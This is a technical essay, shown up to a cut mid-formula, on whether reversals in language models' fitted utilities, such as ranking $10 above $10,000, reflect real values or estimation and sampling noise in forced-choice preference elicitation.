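# Whether non-monotonic preferences in language models are evidence about their values or noise

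## How a model's preferences are elicited, and the question about reversals

A non-monotonic preference is a preference for less of a good over more of it, such as preferring $10 to $10,000. Large language models occasionally appear to have such preferences when researchers show a model two outcomes, ask which it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. The researchers then compute a number for each outcome, called its fitted utility, so that the numbers together reproduce the model's choices as well as possible. Sums of money come out roughly in order of size, but $10 can have a higher fitted utility than $10,000.

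Such a ranking is hard to interpret. The model might be indifferent to money, read the question in an unexpected way, or have an odd value that nobody trained into it on purpose. It might also take the $10,000 every time if asked directly, and the ranking could be a by-product of the arithmetic.

The answer matters because researchers have used this method to draw conclusions about models' values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced a version that several later studies have borrowed. They applied it to 23 models and concluded that the choices of language models reflect coherent value systems, more so in larger models. Some of the values they reported were alarming. On their analysis, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This is an exchange rate, the amount of one good that has the same fitted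 utility as a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such rates only become visible through large-scale analysis, and that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

The most striking results in this literature are inferred from fitted utilities, and the ranking of $10 above $10,000 comes from the same kind of computation. Anyone who accepts the exchange rates as findings about GPT-4o's values but dismisses the $10 ranking as noise needs to explain why the two should be treated differently. The way exchange rates are calculated partly explains this. The researchers fit a smooth curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utilities of many amounts N of the same good, whereas the $10 ranking rests on only two amounts. The curve also rises everywhere if a is positive, so it doesn't show any local misordering of the amounts.

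### The forced-choice question

*Utility Engineering* elicits a model's preferences with forced-choice questions, a format long used in experiments with people. Each question offers two outcomes, written as short sentences such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" or "You receive $10". The prompt describes them as "observations about the state of the world" and includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The outcomes follow as Option A and Option B, and the last line is an instruction to respond with only the letter, which leaves no way to answer "neither" or "it depends".

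A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it computes a probability for each possible next word and the software then draws one at random. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question twenty times, ten with the outcomes in one order and ten with the order swapped, and pool the answers into a single proportion. If 15 of the 20 answers favour the kayak over the $10, the recorded preference for the kayak is 75%. They swap the order because a model's choice can depend on which outcome comes first, which is called an order effect. A model that answers "A" regardless of content ends up at 50%, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

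Twenty answers give a fairly coarse measurement, in steps of five percentage points, though Mazeika and colleagues found in preliminary runs that collecting more answers changed the utilities very little. Instead of sampling answers, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and randomizes which outcome comes first.

The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* use 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs. Asking the model about every pair would take a lot of compute, so an algorithm picks 8,965 of them, or about 7%. On average, each outcome is compared directly with about 36 of the 499 others. The researchers use the fitted utilities to rank the outcomes in the remaining pairs.

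### From answers to a fitted utility

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters for such preferences, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 300, 20 and −5.

Actual choices are too noisy for this definition to apply directly, since a model may pick the kayak one time and the $10 the next. Researchers therefore use a random utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean, making choices probabilistic. They usually use the Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean μ and variance σ². *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same method to questions about schooling, traces the idea to the law of comparative judgment,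 published by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927.

One can picture the model as follows. Each time a question comes up, chance draws a utility for x from one bell curve and a utility for y from another, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that x wins is the probability that this difference is above zero:

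P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Suppose the kayak has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.6, and the $10 has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. In twenty answers, we would expect the model to choose the kayak 14 or 15 times. Some studies simplify the formula by giving every outcome the same variance. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every σ at 1, which would make the probability Φ(0.6/√2), or about 66%, for the same two means.

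To fit the model, the researchers work backwards from the observed proportions to the means and variances that best predict them. With 500 outcomes, they estimate 1,000 numbers from 8,965 proportions. The formula uses only the difference between two means, so adding 5 to every mean would leave all the predictions unchanged. A fitted utility of 0.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other fitted utilities.

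When a fitted utility function "puts $10 above $10,000", the estimated mean for $10 is higher than the estimated mean for $10,000. If the standard deviations stay at 0.6 and 0.8, and the means are 0.30 for $10 and 0.25 for $10,000, the predicted probability that the model takes the $10 is Φ(0.05), about 52%, barely better than a coin flip. If the means were 2.30 and 0.30 instead, the probability would be Φ(2), about 98%. A ranked list would show the same misordering in both cases because it doesn't show the size of the gap, but only the second case is a strong prediction about behaviour.

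To check how well the fitted utilities describe a model's choices overall, researchers hold back some pairs and test whether the fit predicts the model's choice between them. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy, against 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answers at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same framework and found accuracy above 85% in all 28 of its fits. These scores make it hard to argue that the choices are random.

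High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a fit gets any particular pair right. An accuracy of 92% means that 8 in every 100 predictions are wrong, and the score averages over comparisons of every kind. If ten of the 500 outcomes were sums of money, only 45 of the 124,750 pairs would compare one sum with another. A fit could misorder all 45 with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Monotonicity and coherence

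A model's preferences are monotonic if, other things equal, it never ranks less of a good above more of it. In terms of utility, U(n units) ≥ U(m units) whenever n > m. A reversal occurs when the model ranks or chooses less of a good over more of it.

The first qualification in the definition is that the thing has to be a good. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include spending one hour on an essay and spending six hours helping an author edit a novel, and a model that preferred less of this work to more would not be showing a reversal in this sense. Money is a clearer case, since anyone who wants only $10 can accept $10,000 and give the rest away.

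The second qualification is "other things equal", which the forced-choice question does not guarantee. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes describe the world relative to a baseline that the question leaves open, so each model can fill in its own. They give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured, which might assign a low utility to the news that it has been. The question also doesn't specify where the $10,000 comes from.

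Mazeika and colleagues call a set of preferences coherent if it is complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent instead prefers C to A, its preferences are intransitive and form a cycle. The researchers looked for cycles in randomly chosen triples of outcomes and found that the probability of one fell below 1% in the largest models.

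Neither completeness nor transitivity requires that more is better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states that any total ordering of a finite set of items has a matching utility function. For example, there are 24 ways to rank $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 without ties. All are complete and transitive, but only one is monotonic. If an agent likes $10 best, then $10,000, then $100, then $1,000, utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively represent its ranking exactly. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point when they describe utilities as "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold".

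A reversal by itself conflicts only with the observer's assumption that the agent prefers more money to less. It becomes an inconsistency when it forms a cycle with the agent's other preferences. Suppose a model prefers $100 to $10, $1,000 to $100, and $10,000 to $1,000, but also prefers $10 to $10,000. No utility function can reproduce all four choices. The cycle can also include other goods. A model that chooses $10 over $10,000, $10,000 over a kayak, and the kayak over $10 is inconsistent, even though only one of these choices is between two sums of money.

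A model's answers can form such a cycle, but its fitted utilities cannot, because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. The fitting procedure therefore produces a transitive ranking even when the answers contradict each other, and the contradictions appear only as prediction errors. A reversal in the fitted ranking, as in the $10 case, is always consistent with the rest of that ranking, so checking for cycles will not reveal it. To find fault with the reversal, one has to assume monotonicity or go back to the answers.

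### The claim about two kinds of reversal

The question came up in 2025, in a public exchange between Mazeika and a critic who had rerun some of the experiments with the released code. The critic noticed that the fitted utilities ranked some obvious pairs in the wrong order, such as $600,000 above $800,000, and used $10 and $10,000 as a starker illustration. The critic thought it mattered a great deal how such a ranking came about.

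An inferred reversal is derived from the model's choices between each amount and other outcomes. The model may never have chosen between $10 and $10,000. It chose, for example, between $10 and a kayak, and between $10,000 and a horse, and the fit ranked the two sums using comparisons like these. The critic thought such a reversal was almost certainly estimation noise. Mazeika also attributed the swapped amounts to noisy data, but he did not accept that they cast doubt on the fitted utilities as a whole.

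A direct reversal occurs when a model is shown two amounts side by side and picks the smaller one. It can be observed without any estimation, and the critic held that even one would be an interesting result that nobody could dismiss as probable noise. The critic expected none, because the models had picked the larger amount whenever the critic asked them directly about an obvious pair. The proposal was a pilot test on a sample of such pairs. If the models always picked the larger amount, researchers could build monotonicity into the fit from the start and get the same precision with fewer questions.

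This claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The part about inferred reversals concerns the estimation. If that part is right, a reversal should tend to disappear as the researchers add comparisons, and the model should pick the larger sum when asked to choose between the two directly.

A single direct reversal can also be noise, produced by the sampling of the answer rather than by the fit. Mazeika and colleagues collect twenty answers per pair because individual answers vary. A model that chooses $10,000 over $10 in 95% of its responses will still choose the $10 about once in every twenty.

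## How a fitted utility can reverse two amounts that were never compared

In *Utility Engineering*, the model answers questions about only 7% of the pairs, so the fitted utility ranks most pairs without a direct comparison. An algorithm selects the pairs, and it may never pair $10 with $10,000. It also selects which other outcomes each amount is compared with, and those selections can lead the fitted utility to rank $10 above $10,000.

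### How the algorithm chooses the pairs

The method is a form of active learning, in which the answers collected so far determine the next questions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues note that recent work recommends active learning for efficiently finding the comparisons likely to reveal the most about an agent's preferences.

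Mazeika and colleagues start by randomly linking the 500 outcomes so that each has exactly two partners, which makes 500 pairs. The model answers these, and the researchers fit the first utilities. They have only 500 proportions from which to estimate 1,000 numbers, so these utilities are little more than a rough guess. The random links also tend to form several separate rings of outcomes. No answer connects one ring to another, so the data contain no information yet about how outcomes in different rings rank against each other.

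The algorithm then adds pairs in rounds of 500. In each round, for every pair the model has not yet seen, it computes the gap between the two fitted means and the total number of comparisons the two outcomes have had so far. A pair qualifies if its gap is among the smallest 10% and its total is among the smallest 20%. The algorithm draws 500 qualifying pairs at random, the model answers them, and the researchers refit all the utilities. If too few pairs qualify, the algorithm relaxes both limits by a factor of 1.5 and fills any remaining shortfall with random pairs. The default settings give 17 rounds.

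The total is set by the formula 2N log₂ N, where N is the number of outcomes, which gives 8,965 comparisons for 500 outcomes. Mazeika has said that sorting algorithms inspired the formula. Sorting N items takes roughly N log N comparisons because each comparison narrows down where an item can go. Comparing every possible pair would take many more, since the number of pairs grows with the square of N.

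Concentrating on pairs with similar utilities makes sense because the model's choice is harder to predict. Asking whether it prefers a cure for cancer to a coffee mug would reveal little. Mazeika and colleagues report that their procedure gives more accurate utilities than using the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The procedure also tends to correct large mistakes. If an early fit gives $10 about the same utility as a car, the algorithm will tend to compare $10 with cars and similar prizes. The $10 will lose those comparisons, and the next fit will lower its utility.

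Small mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. Suppose the fitted means of $600,000 and $800,000 are very close in every round. About 12,400 pairs belong to the closest tenth, and each round includes 500 of them, so this pair has roughly a 4% chance of appearing in a given round and about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 17 rounds. This is a rough estimate, because the chance also depends on how often the two sums have already come up. Two sums with almost equal fitted utilities may well never appear in the same question.

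In an optional last step, the researchers add "pseudo-labels". They check what the fit predicts for each pair the model never saw. If the predicted probability is above a chosen threshold, they treat the prediction as the model's actual answer, then refit once more. A pseudo-label contains no new information about the model. If the fit confidently predicted that $10 beats $10,000, this step would add that mistake to the data as an observation. A near tie, such as a predicted 52%, would not reach a sensible threshold, so the step can entrench large reversals but not small ones.

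### How much an indirect comparison reveals

In one example, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money. It always chose the car over $1,000, and it always chose $10,000 over the car. With $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first, which counts as choosing each option 50% of the time. This indirect evidence ranks the three sums correctly, although no question compared them with each other.

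The car is useful for comparing the sums because its value to the model lies within their range. GPT-4o would presumably choose either $600,000 or $800,000 over the car every time, so the results for those two sums would be identical. A third outcome helps to separate two amounts only if the model's answers differ between them.

A short calculation makes this precise. It is easiest in the logistic model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model in which the probability that x beats y is

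p = 1/(1 + e^(−(Ux − Uy)))

If the gap Ux − Uy grows by a small amount δ, the probability p grows by about p(1 − p)δ. The researchers estimate p from m answers, and the variance of that estimate is p(1 − p)/m. To convert an error in p into an error in the gap, one divides it by p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated gap is therefore

[p(1 − p)/m] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1/(m·I), with I = p(1 − p)

The quantity I is the information a single answer gives about the gap. It is 0.25 if the choice is a coin flip and about 0.01 if one outcome wins 99% of the time, so it takes about 25 answers to the lopsided question to learn as much as from one answer to the balanced question. In the Thurstonian model, the information falls by a factor of about nine rather than 25.

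Now suppose the model never chooses between the two sums, but compares each of them m times with a kayak. The gap between the sums is the first sum's gap to the kayak minus the second sum's gap to the kayak. The kayak's own utility cancels out, but the two errors add up, so the variance is 2/(m·I). If k different outcomes play the kayak's part, and all the comparisons are equally informative, averaging the k estimates gives a variance of

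2/(k·m·I)

With two such intermediaries, the indirect estimate is as precise as m direct answers, but it takes 4m answers. With 36 intermediaries, its variance is one-eighteenth of the direct estimate's.

Two sums will rarely have all their partners in common. If each had 36 partners chosen at random, they would share only two or three. But the fit also uses longer chains, such as $10 to a kayak to a horse to $10,000. Each comparison acts like a resistor in an electrical circuit, with a resistance of 1/(m·I). Resistances along a chain add up, and each additional chain between two outcomes lowers the total resistance between them. This total, called the effective resistance, is the variance of the estimated gap between the two outcomes.

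A single long chain of comparisons provides little evidence, but there are many such chains. In a well-connected network, most of the resistance between two outcomes comes from the comparisons that include one of them. For two sums of similar value, the variance is therefore close to 2/(36·m·I), about the same as if they shared all 36 partners. With twenty answers per pair (m = 20) and evenly balanced questions throughout (I = 0.25), the variance is about 0.011 and the standard deviation about 0.11.

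A utility gap of 0.11 means the model would choose the larger sum about 53% of the time. A fit with errors of this size will often reverse two sums that close. If the model would choose the larger sum 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6, which is more than forty standard deviations, so sampling error would effectively never reverse them.

Most questions are not evenly balanced, however. In the experiments on lives saved from terminal illness, sums of money served as background outcomes, and Mazeika has said that nearly all of them ended up at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose saving a life beats $10,000 in 99% of answers and beats $10 in 99.9%. The utility gap between the two sums is 2.3, so the model would choose the $10,000 over the $10 about 91% of the time. But the chance that all twenty answers favour the life is 82% for the $10,000 and 98% for the $10. In about four cases out of five,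 both sums lose all twenty times, so these comparisons don't help rank one sum above the other.

The algorithm reduces this problem by favouring pairs with similar fitted means. It cannot do this in the first round, and the random pairs that fill later rounds are also likely to be lopsided.

### One utility for each outcome

The calculation assumes that each outcome has a single utility, whatever the model compares it with. Without that assumption, the kayak's utility would not cancel out, because the kayak might be worth more when the alternative is $10 than when it is $10,000.

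Suppose a model gives money less weight whenever the alternative is a public benefit, perhaps because it treats such questions as a choice between selfishness and charity. Suppose also that, by chance, $10,000 is compared mostly with public benefits, while $10 is compared mostly with mugs and kayaks. The fit accounts for public benefits being harder to beat than mugs, but it cannot account for the lower weight on money, so it attributes the extra losses to the $10,000 itself and sets its utility too low. If the effect is large enough, the fitted utility of $10 ends up above that of $10,000.

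Comparing both sums with the same alternatives would help, because a markdown that affects both equally would cancel out. Asking each question 200 times instead of twenty would only measure the marked-down choices more precisely.

There is some evidence that the choice of pairs matters more than the number of answers. Mazeika says that when his team asked about every pair, the sums of money often came out in the right order. Asking about every pair means that all the sums are compared with the same options, but it also produces about fourteen times as many answers, so this result alone fits either explanation. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that collecting more than twenty answers per pair had little effect on the utilities. If too few answers were the main problem, the extra ones should have made a difference. The evidence is thin because both observations come from informal or preliminary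 work. In a separate check, the fitted means for GPT-4o were more sensitive to the number of answers than to the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Whether models have one utility per outcome is a question for experiments. People systematically violate this assumption in some settings, so it would be unwise to take it for granted in models. A direct comparison doesn't depend on the assumption, because it involves only the two amounts being compared.

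The fitted model makes a further assumption, which may explain why a model can get every direct question about money right and still end up with misordered utilities. Mazeika and colleagues treat the random draws for the two outcomes as independent. Thurstone's general formula allows them to be correlated:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy))

ρ is the correlation between the two draws. It is probably high for two sums of money, because anything about a particular question that makes money seem more attractive to the model than usual should raise the utility of both. If the two sums have mean utilities that differ by 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.6, the model chooses the larger sum 52% of the time when the draws are independent and 97% of the time when ρ is 0.999. The means are the same in both cases, and they are close enough for a small estimation error to reverse their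 order. A model could therefore have ordinary preferences, take $800,000 over $600,000 nearly every time, and still show a reversal in its fitted utilities.

Adding the direct comparison to the data might not remove the reversal. In a fit to all 124,750 pairs, each sum has 499 comparisons, only one of them with the other sum. If all the comparisons are equally informative, the direct one has about 1/250 of the weight in the estimated gap. Even if all twenty direct answers favoured the larger sum, the fitted gap would hardly move. Researchers should therefore check whether the model ever compared the two sums directly, and which it chose, before describing a reversal in the fitted utilities as the model's preference.

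### The misordered sums of money

Noise is a much stronger explanation for a reversal of $600,000 and $800,000, the kind of pair the critic found in the wrong order, than for a reversal of $10 and $10,000.

If the utility of money follows the logarithmic curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, $600,000 and $800,000 differ in utility by a ln(4/3), or about 0.29a. $10 and $10,000 differ by a ln(1,000), or about 6.9a, so an error just big enough to reverse the first pair would have to be 24 times as large to reverse the second.

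A fit that put $10 above $10,000 would therefore need another explanation. The model might be almost indifferent to money, with *a* so close to zero that even a thousandfold difference hardly matters. It might also read the question unexpectedly, or value money differently depending on the alternative. The critic's view that inferred reversals are almost certainly estimation noise is convincing for neighbouring amounts, but less so as the gap between them grows.

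The critic also worried that such errors spread. If the utility of $10 is too high and that of $10,000 is too low, outcomes that the model compared with $10 but not $10,000 will also come out too high, and outcomes that it compared with $10,000 but not $10 will come out too low. The critic is right, but the effect on any one outcome is small. If the model compared a kayak with 36 other outcomes, the kayak's utility takes on only about 1/36 of the error in any one of them, so an error of 0.5 in the utility of $10 shifts the kayak's utility by about 0.014.

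The more serious worry is that if the fit misorders sums of money, it presumably misorders other outcomes about as often, and those errors are harder to notice. Anyone can see that ranking $600,000 above $800,000 is wrong, but nobody can tell by looking whether a kayak belongs above a horse. The critic concluded that the misordered sums cast doubt on the quality of the estimates in general.

Mazeika disagreed because the sums were approximately in order and noisy data will swap some neighbouring sums. He also corrected the critic's expectation that running the algorithm for long enough would put the obvious pairs in the right order. The fit settles within a few thousand steps, so more computation on the same answers does not improve it. Comparing more pairs improves the fit but costs money, and the 2N log₂ N rule was a compromise. Mazeika recalled that the resulting utilities had a 90% to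 97% correlation with those fitted to every pair.

These correlations are high, but many outcomes with similar utilities can still change order. Even at 97%, the two sets of utilities typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the 500 utilities follow a bell curve, a difference of that size moves an outcome in the middle of the ranking by about 50 places. Mazeika is right that swapped neighbours are unsurprising. For the same reason, the order of any two outcomes with similar fitted utilities means very little, even when nobody knows the right order.

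The fit's high accuracy on held-back pairs does not rule out a reversal between two amounts that were never compared, because the held-back pairs are chosen at random and two random outcomes usually have quite different utilities.

Mazeika pointed to another possible check. His team had trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it processes the description. He said it would be "really weird" if the probes' predictions also reversed the order of nearby sums. A probe applies the same formula to every outcome, so an unlucky set of comparisons for one sum should affect the probe's predictions less than it affects that sum's fitted utility. A reversal that also appeared in the probe's predictions would be harder to attribute to the choice of pairs.

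### Assuming that more beats less

The critic suggested that the researchers prevent these errors by recording the obvious answers beforehand, such as that $800,000 beats $600,000 or that saving 20 lives beats saving 10, instead of asking the model.

With ten sums of money among 500 outcomes, this would supply only 45 comparisons, but it could save many more in the exchange-rate experiments, where most outcomes are amounts of some good. Mazeika and colleagues compare lives from eleven countries. If they used ten amounts for each country, there would be 110 outcomes, and the formula would call for about 1,490 comparisons. The researchers could fill in 495 comparisons without asking any questions.

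How the researchers fill in the missing comparisons matters, because the fit uses each choice probability to estimate the size of the gap between two utilities. In the Thurstonian model, a probability of 99% requires the means to differ by 2.33 times the combined standard deviation, √(σx² + σy²). If the researchers entered a 99% preference for the larger amount in every comparison between neighbouring amounts, ten sums of money would have to span about 21 combined standard deviations. The fit would have to stretch the utility of money far beyond what the other comparisons support, or shrink its variances. Either change would distort the exchange rates between money and other goods. Real comparisons can have the same effect if the language model's answers are nearly unanimous.

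A safer constraint would require only that the mean for a larger amount is never below the mean for a smaller one. This fixes the order of the means without specifying the gaps between them. If the unconstrained estimates were 0.30 for $10 and 0.25 for $10,000, and both were equally precise, the constrained fit would set both to about 0.275.

Either version would also hide any real reversal. If a model did prefer $10 to $10,000, the constrained fit would show a tie, and the only sign of the reversal would be slightly worse predictions. The critic was willing to assume monotonicity without testing it, but suggested a pilot test of direct questions in case researchers weren't yet convinced. The pilot would need to be fairly large, because even if a model picked the larger amount in all of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true share of reversals could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence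 level. The result would also apply only to the kinds of goods tested, so a pilot with sums of money wouldn't justify assuming monotonicity for lives or years of healthy life.

The critic had also considered the stronger assumption of building the logarithmic curve into the fit from the start, since the researchers apply it later anyway. Mazeika preferred to estimate the utilities freely first and then look for a curve. A model's utilities need not follow a logarithm, so it is a finding if they do, and the researchers could not have discovered this if they had assumed the curve from the start.

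### The logarithmic curve and the goods it excludes

Individual reversals affect exchange rates less than they affect the ranking, because the curve averages over many amounts. Suppose a good has ten amounts, each with an independent error of about 0.1 in its fitted utility. The error in the average is then about 0.03, which changes the exchange rate by about 6% if a is 0.5. A rate of ten to one would need a difference of 0.5 × ln(10), or 1.15, between the two curves, which is more than random errors that swap neighbouring amounts could produce.

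This is a good reason to trust a large exchange rate more than a single reversal, but it applies only to errors that are independent across amounts. If the model reads the outcomes for one country differently, all ten amounts shift together, and the whole shift carries over into the exchange rate.

The curve does not fit every good. Mazeika and colleagues measure the fit by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the fitted utilities and the curve. If the error exceeds 0.05, they drop the good and do not plot its exchange rates. This is reasonable, since an exchange rate calculated from a curve that doesn't describe the utilities would be meaningless. But the rule also affects which reversals readers can see.

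Suppose nine of ten amounts lie exactly on the curve and the tenth is off by e. The mean squared error is then about e²/10, which exceeds the 0.05 cutoff only if e is above about 0.7. That is a large error, since the fitted utilities in these experiments range from roughly −3 to 3. A smaller error can still put several amounts in the wrong order, but the good stays in the analysis and the smooth curve doesn't show the reversal. A larger error removes the whole good from the analysis, including the reversal.

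The rule has a different effect when a model consistently prefers less of a good. The model's utilities could fit a falling curve closely, with a negative value of a and a small error. The rule on its own would then keep that good in the analysis, even though every pair of amounts is in reverse order. It removes goods with irregular reversals, which could be noise or an odd preference at one particular amount. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the model directly about amounts of the excluded goods.

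## What a direct answer shows, and how it can still be noise

A direct question avoids fitting errors, but a single reversal can still be noise. The model may have picked the smaller amount by chance, because that option came first, or because it misread the question. For a single answer, avoiding fitting errors therefore doesn't justify the critic's view that nobody could dismiss a direct reversal as probable noise.

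### A single answer and the probability behind it

Each answer is a random draw from the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". At a temperature of 1, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the software applies these probabilities unchanged, so a model that assigns 3% to "B" will answer "B" about 3 times in 100.

Some providers also return the logarithms of these probabilities, or log-probabilities. A log-probability of −3.5 for "B" means a probability of e^(−3.5), or about 3%. One request then gives a probability that would otherwise have to be estimated from many answers. An estimate from twenty answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

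*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, returned log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are also less useful for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the final letter, its reasoning has usually settled the choice, so the letter's probability is close to 100% whichever option it chose. Researchers have to run the model many times to measure the randomness in its reasoning.

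A log-probability also describes the response to one exact prompt. Suppose a model picks $10 over $10,000 with 95% probability when asked which "implied state of the world" it prefers, but with 2% probability when asked which sum it would rather receive. The 95% isn't sampling noise, since the model would pick $10 in about 19 of 20 answers. But the model may be interpreting the first question differently. For example, it might pick the more plausible statement, because people receive $10 far more often than $10,000. Only a choice that holds across many wordings is good evidence of how the model ranks the two sums.

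Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording matters. They fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using questions in seven languages, with typos, different phrasings and option labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and the results correlated strongly. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that any particular reversal would persist if the wording changed.

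### How much one reversed answer is worth

Suppose a model answers direct questions about 100,000 pairs of amounts, and it really prefers the smaller amount in 100 of them. It picks the smaller amount in those pairs 90% of the time. In the other 99,900, it prefers the larger amount but picks the smaller one by mistake 1% of the time.

If the researchers ask about each pair once, they will see about 90 reversed answers that reflect a real preference and 999 that are slips. The probability that any one reversed answer reflects a real preference is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. That is about eighty times the probability before they saw the answer, but a slip is still more likely.

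Now suppose they ask about each pair twice, and the two answers are independent. About 81 of the pairs with a real reversal produce two reversed answers, and so do about 10 of the others. The probability of a real reversal is now 81 out of 91, or about 89%. In terms of odds, each reversed answer multiplies them by 90, the ratio of the two response rates:

odds after k reversed answers = (1/999) × (0.90/0.01)^k

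The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model slips only 0.1% of the time, a single reversed answer raises the probability that the reversal is real to 47%. If only 1 pair in 100,000 has a real reversal, two reversed answers raise that probability to 7.5%.

Researchers can measure the slip rate, but they have to guess how common real reversals are. The critic expected to find none, which weakens the claim that a single one would be hard to dismiss, because someone who thinks real reversals are extremely rare should suspect that a single reversed answer is a slip.

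### Repeated answers that are not independent

The jump from 8% to 89% requires independent answers. Suppose the model makes no random errors but misreads 1% of the questions and gets those wrong every time. Asking twice then produces 81 pairs with a real reversal and 999 misread ones, so the probability of a real reversal is 7.5%, slightly lower than after one answer, and asking more times would not raise it.

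At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable answer, so a model that favours the $10 by 51% to 49% picks it every time, and a near tie looks like a firm preference. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this setting when comparing different versions of an outcome with 30 other outcomes. They asked each question ten times in each order, but those twenty answers contain little more information than two, one for each order. They also remark that models commit decisively, with choice probabilities near 0 or 1 instead of 0.5, but temperature 0 would push the observed proportions towards 0 or 1 even if the underlying probabilities were close to even.

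Repeating a question with the options in the same order has a similar problem, because it can miss most of the instability in the answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares a system called JEV with language models on political science tasks. When 493 pairwise questions were repeated exactly, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the two options changed the winner in 8.5% to 8.8% of pairs.

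Some errors persist even when researchers vary both the order and the wording. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, models also judged which of two US cities had the larger population. The errors clustered around particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, was unusually inconsistent about Denver. If a model can be persistently confused about the size of a city, it might also be persistently confused about the size of an unfamiliar quantity, and so consistently choose the smaller amount without preferring less.

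### How many reversals to expect by chance

The more pairs researchers test, the more reversed answers they will see by chance. Suppose they ask about 300 pairs ten times each, and the model always prefers the larger amount but picks the smaller one by mistake 1% of the time. They will get about 30 reversed answers out of 3,000, spread over about 29 pairs. About one pair will have two or more. If they counted every pair with at least one reversed answer as a reversal, they would report about 29 reversals that were all noise.

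Counting a reversal only when the model picks the smaller amount in at least six of ten answers removes the apparent reversals caused by random slips. If a model slips 1% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance of six or more slips in ten answers is about 1 in 5 billion. Random slips at that rate therefore cannot explain why a model with a strong preference for $10,000 would pick $10 most of the time.

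Near ties are harder to rule out. If the model were indifferent in all 300 pairs, each answer would be a coin flip, and it would choose the smaller amount at least eight times out of ten in about 16 pairs. Real preferences probably lie between these two cases, with the model closest to indifference when it compares neighbouring sums.

Ajayi and colleagues used thresholds like these to check their materials. They wrote "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and asked GPT-5.5 ten times whether each step was a clean improvement. They counted a step as clean if at least eight of the ten verdicts agreed and a binomial test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if every verdict were a coin flip. Eight out of ten gives 0.055, so in practice a step needed nine. This standard is reasonable for one pair, but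 about three in 300 indifferent pairs would meet it by chance.

For another test, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k results as significant.

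With 300 pairs, a lone reversal would need a p-value of at most 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Even if the model picks the smaller amount in all ten answers for a pair, the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, which is too high to establish a reversal. Thirteen unanimous answers could be enough, provided they are independent.

### Order effects and indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are not simply errors. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and different amounts of money. At $1,000 and $10,000, its choice did not depend on the order of the options, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. They interpret these "A" answers as an expression of rough indifference between $3,000 and the car.

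Mazeika and colleagues support this with two observations. When the models have no clear preference, they tend to favour the same letter across different pairs. In a small sample of such pairs, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders when fitting utilities also markedly improved predictions for held-back pairs across a wide range of models.

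There is a simpler explanation for the same results. The model may just have a bias towards one position, which decides the matter when the two options are close in value. Let d be the utility gap between x and y, measured in combined standard deviations, and let b be the strength of the pull towards the first option. Then

P(x when x comes first) = Φ(d + b)

P(x when x comes second) = Φ(d − b)

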